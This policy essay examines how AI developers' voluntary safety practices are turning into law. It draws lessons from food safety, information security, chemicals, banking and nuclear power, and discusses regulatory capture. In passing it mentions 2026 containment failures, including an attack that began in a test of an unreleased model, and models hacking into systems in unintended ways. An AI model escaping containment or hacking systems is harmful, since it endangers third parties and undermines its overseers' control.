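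But Illinois also made concessions. Rewind 93.5's local news report *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* describes amendments that answered concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of an audit and the protection of proprietary information. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens can't sue under the law. Some of these changes, such as clearer qualifications, probably improved the audits. Because of the delay, the first audit won't be available until nearly four years after the Seoul summit.

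### When duties went backwards

Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after California's SB 53. The law did not prevent this. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but the new version can be less strict than the old one. The law binds a developer to its latest framework and leaves the developer to decide what that framework promises, so a developer with ten safeguards in January and six in March could obey the law in both months.

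Publishing a justification still has some value because outsiders can criticise it, but the Seoul commitments already expected companies to explain such changes. The law adds a way for the state to pursue a developer that quietly ignores its framework instead of changing it.

Defenders can also argue that a law binding every developer would remove Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, so the company's retreat can support turning voluntary texts into law as much as it undermines trust in them. Wildeford thinks practice usually becomes law slowly, and worries that AI may advance too fast for governments to wait.

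Governments have reversed themselves as well. In October 2023, three months after the White House pledges, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order's threshold for those models, 10²⁶ operations, survived because state legislators copied it into their bills.

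Governments can also weaken a law after passing it. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 on automated decisions in areas such as employment. xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law in May 2026 with one based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado's law did not come from frontier developers' practice, so it is only indirect evidence about SB 53. But it shows that a state can loosen a law within two years of passing it when a large company and the federal government both oppose it.

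### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

The biggest threat to the state laws is federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress could set a ceiling, which would stop states from demanding more than the federal rule, or a floor, which would let them demand more but not less. A floor would prevent states from weakening the existing duties, which they are now free to do.

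The Trump administration has wanted federal policy to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC, the agency that defenders hope will punish broken promises, sought comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws are already pre-empted where they conflict with federal rules.

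None of these measures is a statute, and Zhang and colleagues note that it generally takes an act of Congress to pre-empt the state laws. The administration can still discourage new state laws. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents was "unfixable". A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to try again.

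In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets of the clause.

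The bill loosens regulation in some ways, but it is stricter than the state laws in several others. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer decide their content alone. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is a harder test than whether a company has followed its own rules. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for many violations, or $10 million for defying a suspension order.

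The bill would also make some rules easier to loosen. The new official could raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending at which companies are covered, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. That would make sense if dangerous models kept getting larger, but it would leave smaller models uncovered if they became dangerous too. Emergency orders would expire after 90 days unless the government made a new finding. Once the states had lost the power to add duties, only Congress or the Commerce Department could do so. Fiefia objected even to an earlier draft that would have blocked state laws for only three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

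In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. The outline she released on 19 November would replace the ceiling with a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published the text. Ted Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the new House, has said that he would reject a ceiling and is drafting his own bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

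Lieu has also revived the shutdown requirement that states abandoned. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful systems after a serious incident. But it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill probably would not have covered it.

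By December 2026 Congress had passed neither a ceiling nor a floor. The panellists on 1 December, who included Fiefia, Schruers and the head of EPIC, were not confident that it would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump could veto any bill that passed.

Governments have therefore done more to add duties than to make them hard to remove. Since 2025, they have required companies to report incidents, follow their published frameworks and, in Illinois, submit to audits, but they have left out the promise to stop. Only the EU has a law that clearly makes these duties hard to remove, and it protects the broad duties more than their details. In the US, a company can still rewrite the framework it has to obey, and Congress could override the Illinois audit requirement before audits begin in 2028.

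## What happened when other industries' own practices became the standard

Governments began turning AI companies' practices into law only in 2025, so the long-term results aren't known yet. Decades ago, companies in food, information security, chemicals, banking and nuclear power developed methods for themselves that later became a standard for the rest of their industry. Food and nuclear power probably became safer as a result. Chemical companies mostly improved their reputation, and banks ended up with safety figures that few people trusted.

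### Food safety: from astronauts' meals to an international code

Food companies used to rely mainly on testing finished products. In 1959 Pillsbury, an American food company, began developing food for astronauts, and NASA set strict limits on the bacteria it could contain. Testing enough samples to prove that the food was safe used up most of it, according to Stier and Sperber's *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (2009). Sperber has some stake in this account because he joined Pillsbury in 1972, but NASA's own history, *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, agrees on the main points.

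Pillsbury and NASA developed hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Under HACCP, a manufacturer works out where contamination could enter its process, decides how to control each point, and monitors them. For cranberry sauce, the points include metal detection, heat treatment and checks on acidity. NASA already required its contractors to look for critical points of failure in spacecraft, and the US Army did the same with weapons. Pillsbury adapted the idea to food, so the government was both the customer and the source of much of the method.

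Pillsbury presented HACCP to the rest of the industry in 1971. That summer two people died of botulism from canned soup, and the canners' trade association asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for regulation. In September 1972 Pillsbury trained FDA inspectors at the agency's request, with 11 days of classes and 10 days in canning plants, and the FDA published its rules for canned food in 1973. The knowledge premise best supports this division of labour, in which the company teaches what it knows and the regulator writes the rule.

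Progress then slowed for twenty years. In 1993 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards under two UN agencies, adopted guidelines for applying HACCP. World Trade Organization members recognise Codex standards as meeting international expectations (Weinroth, Belk and Belk, 2018, *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide*). The American meat industry changed little until 1993, when undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain made more than 700 people ill and killed four children. The Department of Agriculture made HACCP compulsory for meat and poultry plants in 1996, 25 years after Pillsbury's presentation. A 2011 law extended similar duties to most other food producers, and the last of them had to comply by 2018.

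Under the 1996 rule, each meat plant writes its own HACCP plan, much as each AI developer writes its own safety framework. But the rule also sets performance standards for Salmonella (Federal Register, 1996), so a plant with contaminated meat fails even if its plan is good. Federal inspectors collect random samples and send them to government laboratories, according to the department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS).

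Meat got cleaner after HACCP. Inspectors found Salmonella in 10.2% of the broiler chickens they sampled in 1998–2000, half the estimated rate before HACCP, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Salmonella declines since HACCP implementation* (2001). Weinroth and colleagues cite a government estimate that HACCP had cut foodborne illness in the US by 20% by 2003. The effect on illness is less certain than the effect on meat. According to WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness*, critics objected that Salmonella in chickens had fallen by about 60% without any change in the rate of human infections. FSIS replied that other foods might have become more contaminated and hidden the benefit.

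Even this rule did not prevent all backsliding. The Consumer Federation of America (2015) blames a court case involving the company Supreme Beef for weakening the agency's power to enforce it.

Stier and Sperber argue that HACCP reached its present status voluntarily, as multinational companies spread it around the world with little help from governments except the Codex text. This seems fair for large exporters, but the Codex text had much less effect elsewhere. In a 2006 study of over 100 food businesses in Ankara, Turkey, only 7% reported using HACCP, thirteen years after Codex adopted its guidelines. Mexican poultry plants reported that their main obstacle was the cost of equipment.

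### Information security: a company code that auditors could use

ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, began as a British standard, BS 7799, which several companies and a government department helped develop. *Information Security* (2002), published by the British standards body BSI, credits a group of leading companies including Shell, BT, Unilever, Marks and Spencer and Midland Bank. O'Reilly's *ISO 27001* describes a joint initiative of the UK trade department and private companies, with a working party that started in 1992. A common account traces BS 7799 to an internal code at Shell, which may have supplied a draft, but the evidence supports only a joint text.

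Most of these companies were users of computer systems. A bank that writes a security code can apply it to its own offices and then require its suppliers to follow it, so it benefits if the code is strict. AI developers who help write rules for AI are in a different position because they sell the product that the rules cover.

BSI had published a code of practice by December 1993, when a minister told Parliament that the trade department welcomed it as a practical guide. The department's own tenders still followed central government's security standards, according to Hansard (1993), the parliamentary record. The code became a British Standard in February 1995, but companies had no formal way to get a certificate until a certification scheme began in 1997. In 1998 BSI added a second part, a specification that an auditor could check a company against. SANS Institute (2004), a security training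 body, dates this part to February 1998, though Packt's *ISO 27001's origin* gives 1999. The code became an international standard in December 2000, and the specification became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005, thirteen years after the working party began.

The code lists more than a hundred security controls for a company to consider, while the specification sets the requirements it must meet to be certified. The Seoul commitments resemble the code without the specification, since they describe what good developers do but give an auditor little to test.

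A company that fails an ISO/IEC 27001 audit pays no fine, though it may lose customers who insist on the certificate. Contracts have therefore made a voluntary standard effectively mandatory for some companies without any legislation. Wide adoption is good evidence that buyers value the certificate, but weaker evidence that certified companies suffer fewer breaches. An AI developer could hold the certificate and still lose its model weights to a foreign intelligence service, because the standard covers how a company manages its security, not whether it can defeat a particular attacker.

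### Chemicals: a code that members marked themselves

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans' opinion of the whole chemical industry fell sharply. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's American trade body, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices.

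The codes specified what a company should do but not what it should achieve. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but chose their own targets, and a company could comply by using less office paper. Each year a member assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies but had never expelled one for falling short.

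In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether self-regulation worked in the chemical industry. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions each year, and covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it is, using the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

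King and Lenox estimated how much a plant of a given size would emit in each branch of the industry each year, because large plants emit more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were from that estimate, then averaged the scores for each firm's plants and tracked the changes from year to year.

Members were dirtier than comparable firms in 1990, when the programme was new, and afterwards they improved no faster. In some statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference disappeared in models that controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but those models relied on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. Member companies could point to the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions,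 which fell by nearly half over the decade, but the programme probably did not cause that fall.

A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), supports the finding on pollution. It covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for the fact that firms chose whether to join. Plants whose owners took part emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners did not.

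The same two economists found a better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) reported that participation reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%, although a second method gave a reduction of only 0.66. Companies may have followed the parts of the code that also saved them money, since an explosion damages the owner's plant and stops production, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

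Responsible Care also helped with the problem that had led companies to create it. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after the programme began, an accident at one firm did less harm to the others. This was a success for the trade association, but it may have been a loss for the public, because companies that fear a competitor's accident have a reason to press each other to improve.

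The association overhauled the programme in 2002 and from 2005 required members to be certified by outside auditors. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King credited the reforms with a positive effect and noted that a government report had partly credited them to his and Lenox's study. But studies that followed plants for longer found little effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either.

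One likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had the right management system, and a company can have one without reducing its emissions. Illinois's annual audits of AI developers could have the same weakness.

### Banking: regulators who relied on the banks' own numbers

Banks must hold capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The amount depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Basel II, a 2004 international agreement between banking supervisors, let large banks calculate the weights with their own internal models if their supervisor approved. The reasoning was close to the knowledge premise, because a large bank had better data about its borrowers than any regulator.

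Suppose a standard formula gives a bank risk-weighted assets of $80 billion. At a minimum requirement of 8%, the bank needs $6.4 billion of capital. If its own model gives $40 billion, it needs only $3.2 billion. The bank then has less capital to absorb losses but higher returns for its shareholders, so it has a strong incentive to prefer the model that gives the lower number.

At the height of the 2008 financial crisis, investors and others lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017). The committee, which brings together banking supervisors from many countries, then found that banks' results varied more than differences in risk could explain. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Reforms to the Basel III Capital Framework* (2018) reports wide variation even among banks with similar businesses. An outsider could not easily tell whether a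 low figure for risk meant that a bank had safe loans or a model that understated its risk.

Regulators corrected this in December 2017 by adding an "output floor". A bank may still use its own model, but the result can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives, according to *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee. In the example, the floor would be $58 billion, and the bank would need $4.64 billion of capital. Banks must also publish the standard formula's result so investors can compare it with the model's.

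The output floor came thirteen years after Basel II, and negotiations over the post-crisis reforms took up most of the last ten. Disagreement about the floor's level delayed the agreement by a year, and the final rules were milder than many had expected, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*. The new floor replaced one already in Basel II, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Basel III Finally Finalized*, so a safeguard can be in the rules for years without working.

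Unlike the chemical association, banking supervisors had the legal power to refuse to approve a model or to require more capital. The problem was that the figure they enforced came from the banks they supervised.

### Nuclear power: an industry body with a regulator behind it

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. President Carter's commission sharply criticised how the industry trained its operators. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants, review training and share lessons. Accounts differ on who prompted it. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits a recommendation from Carter's panel, which reported in October 1979. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, credits industry leaders who acted in less than six months,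 which would put their decision before the report. Wallace is a former nuclear executive and may overemphasise the industry's initiative.

Membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called INPO's assessments "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The commission has left some of its oversight of training to INPO.

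Utilities had several reasons to accept this. Devanney, who writes an opinion blog on nuclear power, stresses that under a federal liability law the plants in effect insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. Camacho confirms that insurers use INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Good practice also saves money, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

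The threat of action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed up INPO's assessments. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His book *Hostages of Each Other* is the main scholarly account of INPO's success.

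The US has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years before that accident, according to Wallace, and have run for roughly ten times as long since. At the earlier rate, there would have been about ten more accidents. But a rate based on one accident is uncertain, and the regulator and the equipment also improved after 1979, so INPO deserves only part of the credit.

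The arrangement now looks less secure. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others are start-ups that have never built a reactor and may see INPO as unnecessary bureaucracy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission plans to reduce its inspections, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. If that culture depends on the regulator, fewer inspections could weaken it just as less experienced companies arrive.

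### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Who wrote the practice | Who could check it | What a firm risked | Time to harden | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACCP | Pillsbury, with NASA and the US Army | Federal inspectors and laboratories | Action by the regulator, later weaker | 2 years for canned food, 25 for meat | Cleaner meat, probably less illness |
| BS 7799 and ISO/IEC 27001 | British companies and the trade department | Independent auditors | Losing the certificate, and customers with it | 13 years to an auditable international standard | Wide adoption |
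| Responsible Care | The trade association | Each firm itself; outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | 16 years to compulsory audits; still voluntary | No faster cuts in pollution, possibly fewer accidents |
| Basel II models | Each bank | Supervisors, using the banks' figures | Higher capital requirements | Part of regulation from the start; 13 years to correct | Ratios that investors distrusted |
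| INPO | The nuclear utilities | INPO's inspectors, with a regulator behind them | Costlier insurance or a forced shutdown | Under a year to begin; still voluntary | No comparable accident since 1979 |

Companies wrote or helped to write all five standards, so their involvement doesn't explain why some worked better than others. King lists penalties first among the features that effective programmes share, followed by impartial checks and a way to revise the rules. The cases mostly support him, but neither penalties nor outside checks were enough alone. Banking supervisors had strong legal powers, yet the ratios they oversaw were still unreliable. Responsible Care brought in outside auditors, and its members' emissions did not noticeably change.

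The programmes with the best evidence of success combined serious consequences for failure with a measure that the company didn't control. Government laboratories test meat plants for Salmonella, and utilities can't hide emergency shutdowns from INPO's inspectors. Chemical companies also faced an independent measure, since the public could read their reported emissions, but Responsible Care attached no consequences to it. Basel II attached serious consequences to its measure, but the banks produced that measure themselves. ISO/IEC 27001 has independent auditors and a commercial penalty, but its effect on breaches is harder to judge.

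Disasters also caused much of the move to stricter standards. Botulism led to the rules for canned food, an outbreak of illness from hamburgers to the rules for meat, Bhopal to Responsible Care, Three Mile Island to INPO, and the financial crisis to the output floor. Only BS 7799 advanced without a disaster. This gives defenders of codification a good argument that a voluntary practice may be worth having even if nobody enforces it at first, because governments in a hurry tend to adopt whatever already exists. When people died of botulism in 1971, the FDA could act within two years because Pillsbury had a method ready to teach. But the same haste could lead governments to adopt a bad practice.

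Five cases can't prove any of this. They are also famous, and codes that companies abandoned quietly rarely attract a study.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

Frontier AI is closest to nuclear power in its number of firms. A few companies can watch each other, and a catastrophe at one would probably bring strict regulation on all of them. But government regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, as King and Lenox point out, so a utility lost little by sharing what it had learned. AI developers compete hard for customers and staff. INPO also had one national regulator behind it, while the leading AI developers work in several countries under different laws. The industry standards authority now planned for AI would need a similar regulator behind it and would have to persuade companies like the reactor start-ups to join.

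A bigger difference is the speed of change. Salmonella is much the same hazard today as it was in 1971, so food regulators could spend 25 years on a rule. AI developers have been revising their thresholds much more often. One way to cope with this may be to follow the HACCP rule, which lets each plant adapt its plan while the regulator holds the required result constant. For AI, the equivalent would be a fixed limit on what a model may do in a government test, and each developer would decide how to meet it.

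However, AI has no agreed test as reliable as a Salmonella culture. A developer that evaluates its own model controls both the test and the threshold. This arrangement resembles Basel II more than any of the other cases. If anything, it is looser, because Basel II required a supervisor to approve a bank's model before the bank could use it.

A regulator could adapt banking's output floor by running a simple standard test on every frontier model. A developer whose own evaluation suggested much less danger could rely on it only up to a fixed margin below the standard result. The standard test would be cruder than the developer's, just as the standard formula is cruder than banks' own models, but it would limit how much a company could gain from weak elicitation. Agreeing on the margin could take years, as it did in banking.

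AI has had no catastrophes to count, so regulators would also need to track a more frequent event, as the nuclear industry does with unplanned shutdowns. For AI, the obvious candidates are containment failures like those of 2026. Companies would have to report each one, including those that harmed nobody.

Independent measurement also requires access, which federal meat inspectors have but Britain's AI Security Institute gets only if a developer grants it. Among the governments that have adopted rules based on developers' practices, the EU comes closest to having a regulator that can step in if self-regulation fails, because the European Commission can evaluate models itself and impose fines.

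## Whether texts based on developers' practice amount to regulatory capture

Under Basel II, supervisors judged banks by figures the banks themselves supplied, and critics fear AI developers have gained a similar position. Many call this regulatory capture, but they use the term for two different complaints. Some think the leading developers want strict rules to keep competitors out, while others think the developers want weak rules so they can carry on as before.

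### What counts as capture

The classic account of regulatory capture is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. A government can do things that companies can't legally do alone, such as fixing prices or barring newcomers from a market, so an industry with enough political influence will try to get the government to use those powers for it. In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways lost short-distance freight to heavy trucks, and states where the railways' hauls were short tended to set tighter limits.

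American regulators still use the argument. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cited Stigler in the FTC's *Seoul International Competition Forum Remarks* (2025) and described his job as enforcing competition law rather than planning markets through rules.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a higher standard of proof. Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's intent and action. An accuser therefore has to say what the public interest required and show that the rules departed from it and that the industry worked to bring this about. It isn't enough to show that a rule is bad or that companies like it, because officials can write bad rules without industry influence and companies sometimes like good ones.

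Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or if the rules and the agency need replacing entirely. It is weak if companies have made the rules less useful but the public still gains from having them, in which case the rules are worth repairing.

Voluntary texts on AI don't fit these definitions well. Nobody has to obey them, so they give companies none of the coercive power that interested Stigler. They can hardly leave the public worse off than having no text at all, unless they make a better text less likely. Stigler's kind of capture could begin only when a government makes such a text legally binding.

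### What experts on AI policy reported

In the 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for signs of capture in US policy on general-purpose AI. They define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, they don't require proof that the industry intended the harm.

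Wei conducted 17 online interviews with experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts were mostly American and included a current and a former congressional staffer, university researchers, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each expert described what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then chose from a table of ways to influence policy the ones they considered most important in AI. Two of the researchers independently categorized the answers, and the other two settled disagreements.

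| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | How companies use it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Proposing default standards, steering discussion towards some risks and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying through private meetings, dinners and trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories and supplying computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details about models, publicising favourable examples |
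| Status | 7 | Relying on executives' prestige and reputation for expertise |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing policymakers through the press |

Agenda-setting is the channel of regulatory capture most relevant to international standards. The experts' examples included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments of 2023, which an executive at a US think tank thought had in effect set the agenda for regulation. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want their existing practices turned into rules because they would avoid new compliance costs while competitors had to catch up. Defenders of basing standards on developers' practices praise the same mechanism for setting a minimum standard, and they describe the companies' motives more generously.

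Most of the experts nevertheless did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent regulation than about rules that shut out competitors, which only three interviewees discussed. One economist thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Wei and colleagues also warned against declaring AI policy captured while the debate continued.

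The counts show how many of the experts interviewed considered a channel important, not how much it changed any rule. Because the experts worked from a prepared table, the counts may partly reflect what was in it. No developers' staff were interviewed, so nobody spoke for the companies. The interviews took place about three months before the Seoul summit, so they can't show whether companies captured the summit's text or any later one.

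To reduce companies' influence, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, and non-industry funding for AI research. They also propose stricter transparency and ethics requirements, better access to policymakers for civil society, and procedural safeguards. Companies could still contribute what they know, but officials would have other sources of expertise. Who pays for that expertise also matters. Interviewees described government posts that depend on outside money, some of it from industry, and the former staffer thought that technical advisers made Congress less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation.

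### The capture argument, premise by premise

The argument that developers have captured international standards has four premises: developers' interests differ from the public's, writing the standards lets them shape the content, the content departs from the public interest, and this harms competitors.

Developers' interests differ from the public's in some respects. A company that releases a model early collects the revenue, while other people may bear much of any harm. Delay is also expensive. Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). But a catastrophe would probably bring strict regulation on every developer, and few customers want an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers. Developers' interests therefore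 conflict with the public's more over speed and disclosure than over preventing disaster. Critics have most reason to scrutinize clauses on delaying a model or publishing bad results, such as the Seoul signatories' promise to stop only "in the extreme".

A company can shape a text without drafting it. Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice, but its central requirement resembles the companies' frameworks. An official who starts with a company's document is likely to spend more time correcting it than looking for what it omits. One of Wei's interviewees, an AI ethics researcher, gave the example of companies that treat diversity in generated images as the main measure of ethical AI, which draws attention away from effects on jobs and inequality. The former staffer added that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else.

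Companies' expertise is a reason to consult them, but a weaker one than the defence assumes, because it also helps them win arguments they ought to lose. Officials can still depart from the text they start with. The EU's drafters started with material that came largely from companies, then added harmful manipulation as a risk and deadlines for reporting incidents. Starting with company material therefore makes some gaps more likely, but it doesn't determine what the final text contains.

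It is harder to show that a text departs from the public interest, because people disagree about what that is. Wei's interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but some interviewees also mentioned innovation or competitiveness. Someone who fears a catastrophe will see company-chosen thresholds as a serious failure, but they may be welcome to people worried about premature rules.

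The best evidence of capture comes from cases where companies visibly worked to weaken a rule. Wei's interviewees cited attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act and to raise the computing threshold above which the strictest duties apply. Another example is the RAISE Act, which lost its requirement for outside evaluation. Those cases concern binding laws, which leave a record of drafts and lobbying. Nobody has published a comparable record for the Seoul commitments, so critics can point to what the text lacks but can't show that companies removed it.

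The claim that competitors bear the cost is closest to Stigler's theory. Suppose a law requires every company to run tests that cost $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but only 0.04% for one that takes in $50 billion. If the larger company already runs those tests, the law costs it nothing extra. A rule based on the leaders' practices can therefore be cheap for the leaders and expensive for everyone else, so the complaints that such rules are too strict and too weak can both be partly true.

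But a voluntary text imposes no costs on a company that refuses to sign, and the American state laws exempt most start-ups from their most extensive duties. A cost to competitors also isn't always a loss to the public. If a careless developer has to pay for safeguards that its rivals already have, the minimum standard is working as intended. Stigler's complaint applies to costs that protect established companies without making anyone safer.

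### Five questions for a new text

Evidence of intent rarely becomes public, so a reader of a new text usually can't prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The reader can more easily check whether the arrangement would let companies get their way if they tried. Five questions cover most of that check.

1. **Does the text cost its authors anything?** If every signatory already does what it promises, the text may be good publicity and little else.
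2. **Who can amend it?** Companies that can rewrite a rule alone can loosen it when it becomes inconvenient.
3. **Who verifies it?** A company that checks itself, or controls what its checkers see, is unlikely to fail.
4. **Whom does it burden?** A rule that costs newcomers far more than its authors needs a clear safety reason.
5. **Can governments exceed it?** A text that blocks or discourages stricter rules does more damage than a weak text that leaves them possible.

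No single answer proves capture, but verification should probably count most, given how differently food safety, chemicals and banking turned out.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The internal controls, the first of the four layers that Cato examined, should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. The signatories also promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

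These commitments will place some burden on the companies if they carry them out. Few company frameworks came close to requiring a regular outside audit. Infosecurity Magazine pointed out that the promise about hacking followed incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed, so it also goes beyond writing down what they were already doing well.

The accord's verification is weaker. It includes no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company hires its own auditor, and the findings go to a committee of the company's own board, according to the clauses reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public. The companies will also meet to establish the standards and best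 practices, so they largely control how the accord develops.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on the first dates. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. The companies committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. So the auditors may start work a month before there are standards to audit against. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that nobody has yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor.

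The accord puts no burden on companies outside it and leaves governments free to go further. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump, however, told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", as ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, replied that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant positive step.

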